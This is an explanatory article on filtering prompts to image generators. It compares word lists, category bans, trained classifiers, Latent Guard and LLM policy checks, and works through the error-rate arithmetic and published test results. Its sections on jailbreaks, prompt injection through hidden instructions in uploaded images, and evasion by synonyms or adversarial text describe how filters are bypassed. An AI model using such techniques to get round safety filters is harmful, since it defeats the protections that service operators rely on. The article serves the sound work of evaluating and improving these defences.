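# Filtering requests to image generators: learned prompt classifiers compared with hard restrictions

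## What a prompt filter is and how its errors are counted

An image generator is a model that makes a picture from a prompt, which is a user's written description, sometimes with an uploaded image to edit. Companies that run image generators publish policies on what people may not make with them. A prompt filter is software that checks each prompt and refuses those that appear to break the policy. Some filters apply a fixed rule, such as a list of forbidden words, while others use a model that has learned to tell violating prompts from harmless ones. Either kind can let through a violating prompt or refuse a harmless one, and any comparison between them depends on how one counts those two errors.

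### The path of a request

When a user asks a chat assistant for a picture, the request goes first to the chat model, the language model that conducts the conversation. The chat model can refuse to start the image tool, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes as the first line of defence. If the chat model does call the tool, a prompt filter examines the text and any uploaded image, and it can stop the request before the generator draws anything. If the prompt passes, the generator makes the picture, and an output check, a model that inspects finished images, can still withhold it from the user. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a classifier before generation and another after it as the conventional arrangement, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a layered version of it. In a service with no chat assistant, the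 prompt filter is the first check.

When a check finds a problem, the system usually refuses the request. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba instead sort prompts into three grades and block only the worst. For the middle grade, they alter the numerical representation of the prompt so that the generator draws something acceptable. Researchers have also put checks inside the generator. Many generators begin with random noise and remove it over a series of steps. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that reads the generator's internal activity at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 and ends the run if the risk score is too high. Stopping early saved between 61% and 72% of the time a full picture would have taken.

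Services check prompts largely to save time and money, even though an output check can examine the actual picture. The five generators that Li and colleagues timed on one graphics card took between 2.4 and 62 seconds per picture, and an output check can reject a picture only after the service has spent that time. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* gives a typical price of $0.04 to $0.35 for a picture from OpenAI's April 2026 model. Developers pay that price, so it is only a rough guide to what a discarded picture costs the company. Prompt filters also take time and computation. Wang and colleagues observe that the need for quick answers pushes services towards small language models. A larger model would judge more accurately but add computation to every request, including the harmless ones.

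The other reason is legal exposure. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 6,432 test prompts, classifies copyright-infringing pictures as a legal liability for the companies that run generators. An output check keeps such a picture from the user, but only after the service has made it.

The order of the stages also affects the consequences of each error. If the prompt filter lets a violating request through, the output check may still catch the picture, but no later stage can reverse the filter's refusal of a harmless one. Wrong refusals also accumulate, because a harmless request has to pass every stage. Three stages that each wrongly and independently refuse 1% of harmless requests together refuse almost 3%.

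### Hard restrictions and learned filters

A hard restriction is a fixed rule that blocks any request meeting a stated condition, regardless of context. The two main forms are word lists and category bans. A word list blocks any prompt containing a listed word or phrase. A category ban blocks a whole kind of request, such as every edit to a photograph of a child, however innocent the edit. A service may need a model to recognise that a photograph shows a child, but once the model has done so, the service blocks the edit regardless of anything else about the request.

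A learned prompt classifier is a model trained on examples of violating and harmless prompts. It gives each new prompt a score, and the service refuses the prompt if the score passes a set threshold. An LLM policy check uses a large language model (LLM) to judge whether a prompt breaks a written policy. It counts as a learned filter because its reading of the policy comes from training, but an operator can change what it refuses by rewriting the policy. Zhang and colleagues write that trained classifiers cope badly with kinds of content missing from their training data. They present filters built on large models as a way to address this weakness, but add that these models need carefully written policies to work well.

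### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Evasion means getting a forbidden image with a request that the filter lets through. Writers discussing evasion often confuse two terms for attacks on language models.

A jailbreak is a request that a user words to get a model or filter to permit what its policy forbids. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it in its glossary of attacks on AI systems as a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on what a model may produce. Prompt injection uses instructions hidden in material that the model reads during its task, such as a web page or an uploaded image. The model follows these instructions as if its user had given them. The attack is possible because an application joins its own instructions and outside content into one text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025 by the NCSC, Britain's cyber security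 agency, states that current language models enforce no security boundary between the two.

For an image service, the difference matters mainly for filters that contain a language model. An LLM policy check reads the prompt alongside its own instructions, so it can in principle treat a sentence in the prompt as an instruction. A word list follows no instructions, so injection doesn't work on it, although a user can still avoid the listed words.

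People do not use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" consistently. Simon Willison, the security researcher who coined "prompt injection", complained in March 2024 that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard catalogues of attacks, OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, file jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. NIST also allows for "direct" prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user. The two overlap in image editing when someone uploads a picture containing hidden instructions, hoping for a forbidden edit, because this is an attempt to jailbreak the system through injection. Separate terms are still useful because in the classic injection the user is innocent and a third party planted the instructions.

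### Four outcomes and three ratios

Engineers treat a refusal as a positive result, much as a doctor treats a test that finds a disease. Every decision a filter makes then has one of four outcomes. A violating request that the filter refuses is a true positive, and one that it lets through is a false negative. A harmless request that it refuses is a false positive, and one that it lets through is a true negative. From counts of these come three ratios:

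recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

false-positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Recall, which many papers call the true-positive rate, is the share of violating requests that the filter catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Precision is the share of its refusals that were correct. Researchers call a false positive over-refusal when the service's own policy allows the request. Precision depends on how common violating requests are, because it counts refusals of both violating and harmless requests. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated within only one of those groups, so neither changes merely because violating requests become rarer.

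Counting errors requires first sorting the requests into violating and harmless. A researcher can judge a request by what the prompt asks for or by the picture it produces, and the results can differ widely. When Wang and colleagues ran their risky prompts through five generators, the share that produced a picture flagged as risky ranged from 22% to 94%, depending on the type of content and the generator. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 uses the picture, defining recall as the share of violating images that the checks on the prompt or the image would have caught. Li and colleagues instead want their detector to stop a risky prompt whether or not the generator would have complied. The same filter may therefore have a recall of 90% under one definition and a quite different recall under another.

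### Thresholds and the curve they trace

A filter needs a threshold to turn scores into decisions. Lowering the threshold catches more violating requests but also refuses more harmless ones. Li and colleagues set their threshold using only harmless prompts. They score 200 that were not used to train the detector. For each new request, they count how many of the 200 score at least as high, add one, and divide by 201. They refuse the request if the result is 0.075 or less, which means that at most 14 of the 200 harmless prompts scored as high as the request did.

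If future harmless requests resemble those 200, which is a demanding condition, the rule should wrongly refuse no more than about 7.5% of them on average. Li and colleagues also tested several filters on 1,600 harmless prompts that closely resemble forbidden subjects, and a text classifier wrongly flagged 38% of them. Their own detector, after adaptation on 200 prompts of the same type, wrongly flagged 5% with one generator and 8% with another. A false-positive rate therefore applies to a filter on a particular population of harmless requests, and it may not hold for a different one.

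The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a filter's recall against its false-positive rate at every threshold. It runs from the point where the filter refuses nothing and both rates are zero to the point where it refuses everything and both are 100%. A filter that refused at random would trace a straight diagonal between these points. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the plot as one number, the probability that a randomly chosen violating request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC is 0.5 for a filter that scores requests at random and 1 for one that separates violating from harmless requests perfectly.

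AUC is useful for comparing classifiers before anyone has chosen a threshold, and a higher AUC often goes with higher recall. Li and colleagues tested three versions of their detector, with AUCs of 0.885, 0.917 and 0.980. At a false-positive rate of 5%, these caught 83%, 86% and 95% of unsafe prompts. But AUC weights all false-positive rates equally, including rates of 40% or 70% that no service would tolerate. Rates below 1% account for only a hundredth of the plot's area, so a classifier could in theory catch no unsafe prompts at those rates, catch all of them at higher rates, and still have an AUC of 0.99.

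A word list has no threshold, because a prompt either contains a listed word or does not. The list therefore gives a single point on the plot, with one recall and one false-positive rate. The operator can move the point only by editing the list, and adding a word can never lower either rate. An LLM policy check that returns only yes or no also gives a single point. To compare a list with a classifier fairly, an evaluator sets the classifier's threshold so that both refuse the same share of harmless prompts and checks which catches more harmful ones, which the classifier's AUC alone does not show.

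### Why the base rate matters

The base rate is the share of all requests that are violating. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1% are violating, and runs a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The filter refuses 9,000 of the 10,000 violating requests and 9,900 of the 990,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 9,000 / 18,900, or about 48%, so more than half of the requests it refuses are harmless.

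The table keeps recall at 90% and the total at one million requests, and varies the rest.

| Base rate | False-positive rate | Right refusals | Wrong refusals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 50% | 1% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

In general, writing *b* for the base rate, *R* for recall and *F* for the false-positive rate:

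precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

When *b* is small, harmless requests far outnumber violating ones, so precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate, *F*. In the first row, raising recall from 90% to 100% would lift precision only from 48% to 50%, while cutting *F* to a tenth of its value would lift it to 90%. The 1% base rate is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic. OpenAI warns in its system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 that its test prompts do not reflect how often such prompts arrive in live traffic, and neither card gives the live rate.

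Experiments rarely use anything like a realistic mix. Li and colleagues, for instance, pair each collection of unsafe prompts with an equal number of harmless ones. On a test set of that kind, with *n* prompts of each type, a filter makes *nR* correct refusals and correctly passes *n*(1 − *F*) harmless prompts. Dividing by the total of 2*n* gives its accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right:

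accuracy = (*R* + 1 − *F*) / 2

For the filter in the example this is (0.90 + 0.99) / 2, or 94.5%. Another filter with 99% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has the same accuracy, (0.99 + 0.90) / 2. In live traffic with a 1% base rate, the second filter would miss only 100 violating requests where the first missed 1,000, but it would refuse 99,000 harmless ones, and its precision would be about 9%. Accuracy on a half-and-half set is the same for both filters because it depends only on the difference between *R* and *F*, whereas precision depends on their ratio and on the base rate.

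Measuring accuracy on live traffic would not help much either. If 1% of prompts should be refused, a filter that refuses nothing is right 99% of the time, while the filter in the example is right 98.9% of the time.

Reporting recall at a fixed false-positive rate, as Li and colleagues do in their main comparison, is much more informative, though they fix the rate at 5%. At that setting their detector's average recall was 94.5%, which would mean a precision of about 16% at a 1% base rate. Testing at much lower rates takes many more harmless prompts than the 300 they used to set the 5% level. A filter that made no mistakes on 300 harmless prompts could still, at the 95% confidence level, have a false-positive rate of about 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an experimenter would need about 3,000 harmless prompts with no wrong refusals.

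## How word lists, category bans and learned classifiers reach a decision

The simplest prompt filter compares strings of characters, and the most elaborate uses a large language model to judge the prompt against a written policy. Most of the differences between designs in cost, upkeep and typical mistakes come from what they compare the prompt with.

### Word lists

A word list needs a rule for what counts as a match. Discord's *Auto Moderation*, the developer documentation for the chat platform's moderation tools, describes the usual options. Whole-word matching requires a listed term to stand alone between spaces. Prefix matching requires a word to begin with the term, and suffix matching requires a word to end with it. Substring matching, which Discord calls "anywhere", accepts the term at any position, even inside a longer word. All four rules ignore capitalization.

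The same word list can block different requests depending on how it matches text. If a service lists "kill" and uses substring matching, it will refuse a request for a picture of a cast-iron skillet. Whole-word matching allows "skillet" but misses "killed" and "killing" unless the list also contains them. A difference in spacing can also prevent a match. In an example on Discord's help page, the term "Test Filter" matches "test filter" but not "testfilter".

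Operators have two ways to cover variant spellings. One is normalisation, which converts the prompt to a standard form before comparing it with the list, for instance by changing capitals to lower case and removing punctuation. The other is to replace the listed term with a regular expression, a pattern that matches many strings. Discord recommends such patterns against deliberate misspellings and suggests that one pattern can replace 50 separate entries. Both methods can create new false positives. For example, a filter that removes spaces to catch split-up words will find "kill" in "task illustration".

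The matching routine checks only whether a prompt contains the listed characters. If "murder" is on the list, a request for a murder scene and a request for a murder-mystery dinner poster get the same result. Operators can add exceptions, up to 100 per keyword rule on Discord, but each exception covers only the phrase entered.

Keyword lists work best when the forbidden things have names. Someone can write down the names of most famous cartoon characters, but there is no comparable list of the ways to describe an injury. Zhang and colleagues built a keyword filter for their collection of test prompts, with 1,082 terms in 14 categories. Logos, political figures and cartoon characters account for 840 of the terms. The other 11 categories, which include bloody content, weapons and drug crime, have 20 to 34 terms each.

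Searching a short prompt for a few thousand terms takes almost no computation. Microsoft's Azure moderation service lets customers list up to 10,000 terms and stop the analysis at the first match, before the classifier runs. Edits usually take effect within five minutes. The service also reports which term matched and where, so a customer can trace a wrong refusal to one entry and delete it. Anyone who can read the list can predict its decisions. But Microsoft describes its classifiers as sufficient for most moderation and offers lists as a supplement for terms that matter to a particular customer.

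### Category bans

Operators can state the condition for a category ban briefly. In Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API*, a reference for developers who use Google's models, a single setting for pictures of people can allow everyone, only adults, or nobody.

A category ban still needs software to detect whether a request falls into the banned category. Google Cloud publishes a table of the codes its image service returns when it blocks something, with separate filters for children, photorealistic celebrities, and people and faces in general. The child and celebrity filters check both prompts and finished pictures, but the filter for people and faces checks only finished pictures, presumably because a prompt for "a busy market" implies people without mentioning any. Google Cloud does not explain how the detectors work, but a ban that relies on a learned model is subject to that model's mistakes.

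A post on Google's developer forum, *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, appears to show a detector mistaking a common name for a celebrity's. The developer had asked for a close-up of a man called John Smith with short brown hair and a sharp suit, in a request that allowed pictures of adults. The service refused and returned a code that Google Cloud lists for its celebrity filter on prompts. If the code meant the same thing at the time, the detector treated "John Smith" as a celebrity's name. A single complaint isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

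A ban's false-positive rate therefore has two parts. Let *h* be the share of harmless requests that fall within the banned category, *r* the share of those that the detector recognises, and *f* the share of other harmless requests that it wrongly places in the category. Then

false-positive rate = *hr* + (1 − *h*)*f*

Suppose a ban covers edits to photographs of children, which make up 5% of harmless requests, and its detector recognises 95% of these edits and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The ban then refuses 4.75% + 0.95% = 5.7% of harmless requests. Even with a perfect detector, it would refuse 5%, because the rule itself prohibits those harmless edits.

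Whether that 5% counts as error depends on the purpose of the ban. If the service's policy is that nobody may edit photographs of children, the refusals are correct. If the policy forbids only abusive edits and the ban is a means of stopping them, the refusals are false positives. The case for a ban is that it is usually easier to tell whether a photograph shows a child than whether an edit is abusive. Under the ban, an abusive edit gets through only if the detector fails to recognize that the photograph shows a child.

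### Classifiers trained on examples

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the conventional way to build a safety classifier. People write a policy, use it to label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and train a model on those labeled examples. The classifier learns a boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones, without ever being given the policy.

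In *DiffGuard*, El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) built a small classifier of this type for image prompts. They started from three existing language models with 67, 82 and 125 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. Collections of explicit prompts were scarce, so the team assembled about 250,000 texts from other sources, roughly 60% of them safe. The safe texts were mostly image captions and ordinary prompts for the generator DALL-E. The unsafe texts were captions of sexual images, descriptions of violent and nude scenes from IMDb's guides for parents, titles of gore videos, and abusive Wikipedia comments. The team also tested a cleaning step that put all text into the same case and removed numbers, punctuation and web addresses.

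A model of this kind splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through several layers, and in each layer every token's vector takes in information from the others. "Shot" therefore ends up with one vector beside "camera" and another beside "soldier". A final layer produces a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a total penalty, or loss, over all the examples:

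loss = −Σ [*w*<sub>safe</sub>(1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*) + *w*<sub>unsafe</sub> *y* log *s*]

Here *s* is the score, and *y* is 1 for an unsafe prompt and 0 for a safe one. The penalty grows as an unsafe prompt's score approaches 0 or a safe prompt's score approaches 1. Each weight *w* is one minus that class's share of the data. If 60% of the prompts are safe, the weights are 0.4 for safe prompts and 0.6 for unsafe ones, so the penalty for a mistake on an unsafe prompt is 1.5 times as large as for an equally bad mistake on a safe one.

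The service then compares the score with its threshold. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) gives an example from another classifier, which uses the same base model as the smallest DiffGuard and flags prompts that score above 0.5. A description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it scored 0.07. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the description in African American Vernacular English, it scored 0.69, enough for a refusal, although the scene was the same. A learned classifier uses context, but that includes any feature of the wording that happened to occur mostly with one label in training. The score comes without a reason, so an operator would need further tests to find out which words produced the 0.69.

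Changing a learned classifier's policy is laborious. Suppose a service that uses DiffGuard decides to forbid company logos. DiffGuard's unsafe training data consists of nudity, gore and abuse, so moving the threshold won't make it block logos. The operator has to collect prompts for logos, label them and retrain the model. Training is quick; El Khader and colleagues needed about 40 minutes for the smallest model and under an hour and a half for the largest. Most of the delay comes from gathering and labelling examples, which OpenAI calls time-consuming and costly.

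El Khader and colleagues also tried a model that needs no labelled prompts. It scores whether a prompt implies a given statement about its topic, a task it learned from general collections of paired sentences. The researchers set the threshold at 0.95 for ordinary use and 0.8 where missing a prompt would be serious. An operator can add a topic to this kind of filter by describing it.

### Latent Guard

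*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) combines an editable list with a learned model. The operator lists forbidden concepts, such as "murder", and the filter checks prompts for them by meaning. It should refuse both "a man gets murdered" and a prompt that describes a murder in other words.

Latent Guard starts from the generator's own text encoder, which turns a prompt into vectors that guide image generation. Liu and colleagues used CLIP, an encoder that several well-known generators share, and left it unchanged. The encoder produces one vector for each token of the prompt and of the listed concept. Comparing these vectors directly works badly because harmless words also affect the result. In "a man gets murdered", for example, only the last word relates to murder.

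The added part, a cross-attention layer, is meant to pick out the relevant words. It computes a set of vectors called queries, *Q*, from the concept, and two further sets, keys *K* and values *V*, from the prompt. It then calculates

*A* = softmax(*QK*<sup>T</sup> / √*d*)

*h* = *AV*

The product *QK*<sup>T</sup> gives a relevance score for each pair of concept and prompt tokens. Dividing by √*d*, where *d* is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and *h* is the weighted average of the values. The layer does this 16 times in parallel with different learned settings and merges the results into one vector for the prompt. Because the queries come from the concept, the same prompt gets a different vector for each concept on the list. When the concept is "murder", most of the weight should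 fall on "murdered". The layer has 1.3 million parameters, and the encoder beneath it has 63 million.

To train their classifier, Liu and colleagues had a language model write short captions for each of 578 harmful concepts, then rewrite each caption without the harmful content. For example, "A man gets murdered" might become "a man gets kissed". This gave them 32,528 unsafe training prompts and as many safe ones.

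The training is contrastive, which means that the layer learns from what belongs together and what doesn't. Each step takes a batch of 64 different concepts, with one unsafe prompt and its safe rewrite for each. For a concept *c*, the matching item *p* is its own unsafe prompt. The other 63 unsafe prompts and all 64 safe ones form a set *N* of 127 items that do not match. In its standard form, the loss for one concept is

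loss = −log [*e*<sup>sim(*c*,*p*)/τ</sup> / (*e*<sup>sim(*c*,*p*)/τ</sup> + Σ<sub>*n* in *N*</sub> *e*<sup>sim(*c*,*n*)/τ</sup>)]

where sim is the similarity of two vectors and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss falls as the matching prompt moves closer to the concept than the other 127. The safe rewrite is especially useful because it often shares its subject with the unsafe prompt, so the layer has to separate the two by the harmful part. When Liu and colleagues left the safe prompts out of training, the filter lost most of its ability to recognise synonyms. A full training run took about half an hour on one graphics card.

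In use, the filter calculates the cosine distance between each concept's vector and the vector it has computed for the prompt with that concept:

distance = 1 − (*h*<sub>*c*</sub> · *h*<sub>*p*</sub>) / (|*h*<sub>*c*</sub>| |*h*<sub>*p*</sub>|)

The distance between the prompt's vector and a concept's vector is 0 when they point the same way and grows as they diverge. Latent Guard refuses the prompt if the distance is below a threshold for any concept on its list. An operator can adjust this threshold without changing the concepts, an option a word list doesn't offer.

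The operator can add a concept without retraining by running the new term through the encoder once and storing the result. Liu and colleagues give the example of adding a new president's name after an election. Their filter recognised many of the 145 test concepts kept out of training.

In tests by Liu and colleagues, checking a prompt against 578 concepts took about 1 millisecond and 13 megabytes of memory. These figures cover only the added layer, since the generator has to encode the prompt anyway. With up to 3,000 concepts, the longest check took about 35 milliseconds. A language model with 7 billion parameters took 0.383 seconds to classify each of the same prompts, which is hundreds of times longer than the 578-concept check but still short compared with the time it takes to generate an image.

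Latent Guard shares a word list's main weakness, because it tests whether a prompt contains a concept, not how the prompt uses it. The training data made this worse because the safe prompts were rewrites with the harmful content removed, so the layer had little chance to learn that a harmless prompt may contain a listed concept. The instructions for writing captions gave a protester's sign with the word "fascism" crossed out as an example of what to avoid. Liu and colleagues stress that the results depend heavily on which concepts the operator lists. A service that changes its generator's text encoder must also retrain the layer.

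The filter can at least report which concept came closest, if the list is written in words. The safety check distributed with the image generator Stable Diffusion makes a similar comparison on finished pictures, but its developers released the 17 forbidden concepts only as vectors. El Khader and colleagues recount that researchers had to reverse-engineer the vectors to discover that all 17 concerned nudity, which left violence unfiltered.

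### LLM policy checks

In an LLM policy check, software combines the written policy, the user's prompt and instructions for the answer's format into one input. The model returns a label, and ordinary code turns it into a pass or a refusal. Triton AI's *Safety and security*, a guide from the University of California San Diego, gives a small example in which the policy classes a request for credentials or secret keys as a violation and requires an answer in a fixed data format. The guide uses gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in versions of 20 and 120 billion parameters. Before giving the label, the model writes out its reasoning, which the developer can read.

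Some of this ability comes from special training. OpenAI trained an earlier internal version by rewarding it when its verdicts matched human experts' verdicts. Developers can also use a general-purpose model. *AtelierEval* (2026), which tests how well people and language models write image prompts, uses GPT-5.2 to check every prompt for violence, sexual content and other standard categories before an image is generated.

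OpenAI seems to have moved its image service from special-purpose text classifiers toward checks based on LLMs. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes classifiers that screen requests before they reach the generator. The September card for version 2.5 describes "LLM-based policy checks" at the same point and does not explain the change. In both versions, another model then examines the text and any uploaded pictures.

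An LLM policy check can use more context than any of the other designs, including the whole prompt, the earlier conversation and, if the model accepts images, any uploaded pictures. The pictures matter for edits, because "put her in this scene" may be innocent or abusive depending on what they show. The policy can also contain exceptions that a word list can't express, such as allowing blood in medical illustrations.

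Rewriting the policy changes the filter at once, but poor wording can cause errors. A policy against "pictures containing blood" would block a surgical diagram. Changing the wording to "pictures that dwell on injury" would probably let the diagram through, but the result would then depend on how the model interprets "dwell". OpenAI expects developers to revise their policies repeatedly, and developers need labelled prompts to check whether each revision helped. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

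The written reasoning is easier to review than a score alone, but the model generated it, and it may not reflect what determined the verdict.

The other drawback of safety reasoning is the computing power it uses. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had taken up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. To reduce this in areas such as biology, OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out the relevant content and sends only that to the larger model. The small classifier must have high recall, because anything it misses never reaches the larger model. If the small classifier catches 98% of violations and the larger model catches 95% of those, together they catch about 93%. In return, the system refuses a harmless request only if both models flag it.

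### Two prompts through each filter

Suppose a service forbids gory pictures and realistic pictures of living politicians in invented events. One user asks for "a blood orange tart on a marble counter". Another asks for "a press photograph of the prime minister taking an envelope of cash". The first request is harmless but contains the word "blood", while the second breaks the policy using only ordinary words. The outcomes below are predictions based on each design, not test results.

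A word list that contains "blood" blocks a request for a blood orange tart, whether it matches whole words or substrings, until somebody adds an exception for blood oranges. It allows a request for a fake photograph of a politician with an envelope of cash, because "cash" and "envelope" are too common to ban. A list of politicians' names doesn't help if the prompt identifies the politician only by office.

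A ban on pictures of real politicians allows the picture of a tart. If the detector links "the prime minister" to a real person, the ban blocks the fake photograph, but it also blocks an official portrait.

DiffGuard would probably pass both prompts. Its safe training data includes 110,000 captions and ordinary prompts, which the tart prompt resembles, and its unsafe data contains nothing about political deception.

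Latent Guard's decisions are harder to predict. If "blood" is on the list, the cross-attention layer should give that word a large weight, but the encoder's output also depends on the surrounding words, so the tart might end up on either side of the threshold. The fake photograph passes unless the operator has listed something like "bribery". The filter would then probably block it, along with a cartoon about bribery in ancient Rome.

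An LLM policy check should allow the request for the tart, since a dessert is not gore, and refuse the one for the photograph because it combines realism, a serving politician and an invented crime. But if the policy said "named politicians", the model might reasonably classify the photograph request as naming nobody.

### Languages other than English

A word list covers only the languages of its entries. Microsoft's ready-made profanity list is in English, and a customer who wants to filter another language has to write the terms. Discord's whole-word rule also depends on spaces between words, which Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not normally use.

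A learned filter's coverage depends on its training data. Kim and colleagues left Latent Guard and the classifier that flagged the unmade bed out of their German and Arabic tests because both work only in English. They did test OpenAI's Moderation API, a general-purpose text classifier. It caught 30% of risky image prompts in standard American English, 32% in standard German and 28% in standard Arabic, but 24% in Bavarian and 25% in Egyptian Arabic. Its detection rate differed less between English and standard German or Arabic than between standard German and Bavarian.

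Dialect can also cause wrong refusals. The classifier from the unmade-bed example refused 16% of harmless prompts in standard American English and 44% in Chicano English. Kim and colleagues then trained a model of the same type on standard English alone and found a similar bias, which almost disappeared once dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data. This result is probably too optimistic for real use, because one language model wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing. The retrained classifiers were also almost perfectly accurate, which suggests that the test was easy.

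Adding whole languages takes far more data. *PolyGuard* (2025), a safety classifier for chatbots, used 1.91 million training samples to cover 17 languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) has 33,416 entries for each of its Indian languages, largely machine-translated from English with the original safety labels kept. Multilingual classifiers such as PolyGuard remain mainly text-only, which limits their use for image editing, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026).

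A large language model can usually read a prompt in one language and apply a policy written in another, but it may not do so equally well in every language. The Nemotron paper notes that safety training centred on English often fails on translated prompts and on languages with little training data.

| Filter | Cost per prompt | Speed of change | Explainability | Use of context | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
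| Word list | Almost nothing | Minutes | Full: names the matching term | None beyond listed phrases and exceptions | Only those of its entries |
| Category ban | That of its detector | Immediate for an existing category; a new one may need a new detector | Clear rule, opaque detector | Only to decide whether the request is in the category | Those of its detector; less of an issue for pictures |
| Trained classifier such as DiffGuard | Low | Slow: new examples and retraining | Low: a score without a reason | Surrounding words, including irrelevant features of style | Those of its training data |
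| Latent Guard | About 1 millisecond for 578 concepts, on top of text encoding | One encoding per new concept | Partial: names the closest concept | Helps to detect a concept, not to judge its use | English |
| LLM policy check | High: 0.383 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model in 2024 | As fast as someone can rewrite the policy | Readable reasoning, not always reliable | Whole prompt, conversation and, with some models, images | Many, with uneven reliability |

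## Experiments that run several filters on the same prompts

Two of the largest comparisons of these filter designs on fixed sets of prompts appear to conflict. In a 2024 test, a word list did slightly worse than chance once synonyms replaced the forbidden words. In a 2025 test, a word list blocked more risky prompts than a trained classifier did. Most of the disagreement comes from where each team got its word list and whether the team tested any harmless prompts.

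### Word lists against synonyms

Liu and colleagues built CoPro, a collection of 226,104 prompts covering 723 harmful concepts, to test Latent Guard, the filter that looks for listed concepts by meaning. A language model wrote most of the prompts. The harder half of the test used the 145 concepts that the team kept out of training, with 9,826 unsafe prompts and as many safe ones.

Each unsafe prompt came in three versions. The explicit version named the concept. A language model produced the synonym version by replacing the name with a word of similar meaning. An optimisation program produced the adversarial version by replacing the name with text that the generator's encoder turns into nearly the same vectors. All three tests used the same safe prompts.

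The word-list filter searched each prompt for the 145 concepts as substrings. The team also asked a 7-billion-parameter language model, small and dated by current standards, to classify each prompt without a list. The table gives the accuracy of each filter.

| Filter | Explicit | Synonym | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.895 | 0.482 | 0.494 |
| LLM | 0.746 | 0.757 | 0.862 |
| Latent Guard | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.819 |

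The list had the best score of all on explicit prompts and the worst on the other two. Since half the prompts were safe, the accuracy formula for half-and-half sets applies, and it rearranges to

*R* − *F* = 2 × accuracy − 1

where *R* is recall and *F* the false-positive rate. For an accuracy of 0.482 this gives −0.036. The list therefore flagged slightly more safe prompts than unsafe ones, a difference of about 350. A filter that let everything through would have scored 0.5.

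The list flagged some safe prompts because substring matching also finds its terms in harmless phrases. One of the 145 concepts is "shoot", which also matches "photo shoot". Liu and colleagues do not report the list's false-positive rate, *F*, but their accuracies give a range for it. Recall, *R*, cannot be negative, so the synonym score means that *F* was at least 3.6%. On explicit prompts *R* − *F* was 0.79, and recall cannot exceed 100%, so *F* was at most 21%.

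All three tests used the same safe prompts and thresholds, so each filter's false-positive rate stayed the same. The change in a filter's recall between two columns is therefore twice the change in its accuracy. When synonyms replaced the listed words, recall fell by 83 percentage points for the word list and by 9 for Latent Guard.

A longer list helped only a little with synonyms. In the other half of the test, with the 578 training concepts on the list, it scored 0.549 on synonyms, because some of them were listed terms themselves. It scored only 0.805 on explicit prompts. Those prompts still contained listed words, so the most likely reason for the lower score is that 578 terms match more harmless prompts than 145 do.

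The LLM's recall was 23 points higher on adversarial prompts than on explicit ones, although the alterations were meant to make detection harder. Perhaps it flagged prompts because their text was garbled. None of the safe prompts had been altered in the same way, so a filter could do well on this test by flagging anything that looked strange.

The adversarial test also favoured Latent Guard. The optimisation program tried to make the encoder produce the same vectors for the altered prompt as for the original. Latent Guard uses those vectors as its input, so the two prompts should be much alike to it, while a word list checks only the new characters. The experiment did not include any attempt to find text that would get past Latent Guard itself.

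Two outside collections, both containing prompts that people had posted online, were harder to filter. With all 578 concepts, Latent Guard scored 0.794 on the first and 0.701 on the second, compared with 0.752 and 0.650 for the LLM and 0.472 and 0.485 for the word list. The team reset Latent Guard's threshold for each collection, which a service cannot do for requests it has not yet received. With a random half of the concepts, Latent Guard's scores dropped to 0.600 and 0.629.

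### A word list that beat a classifier

Zhang and colleagues' results were much more favourable to word lists. They ran their 6,432 risky prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early public generator, with different filters attached. The generator drew two pictures per prompt, and they counted a prompt as successful if a detector found the intended risky content in either picture.

Without a filter, 79.0% of prompts produced a risky picture, averaged over 14 categories. A keyword list cut this to 11.9%. The published figures are 17.0% for a trained text classifier and 8.9% for a combination of four filters (the list, the classifier and two image classifiers).

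The 17.0% average for the text classifier is probably a mistake. Its results in the 14 categories average 24.7%, while every other average in the table matches its row. The classifier's result in the last category is also 17.0%, so somebody may have copied the wrong cell. If so, the list's lead was larger than the published averages show.

| Category | No filter | Keyword list | Text classifier |
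|---|---|---|---|
| Logos | 73.7% | 2.3% | 62.7% |
| Cartoon characters | 82.6% | 3.0% | 58.8% |
| Political figures | 91.4% | 17.8% | 30.7% |
| Bloody content | 67.6% | 11.6% | 26.1% |
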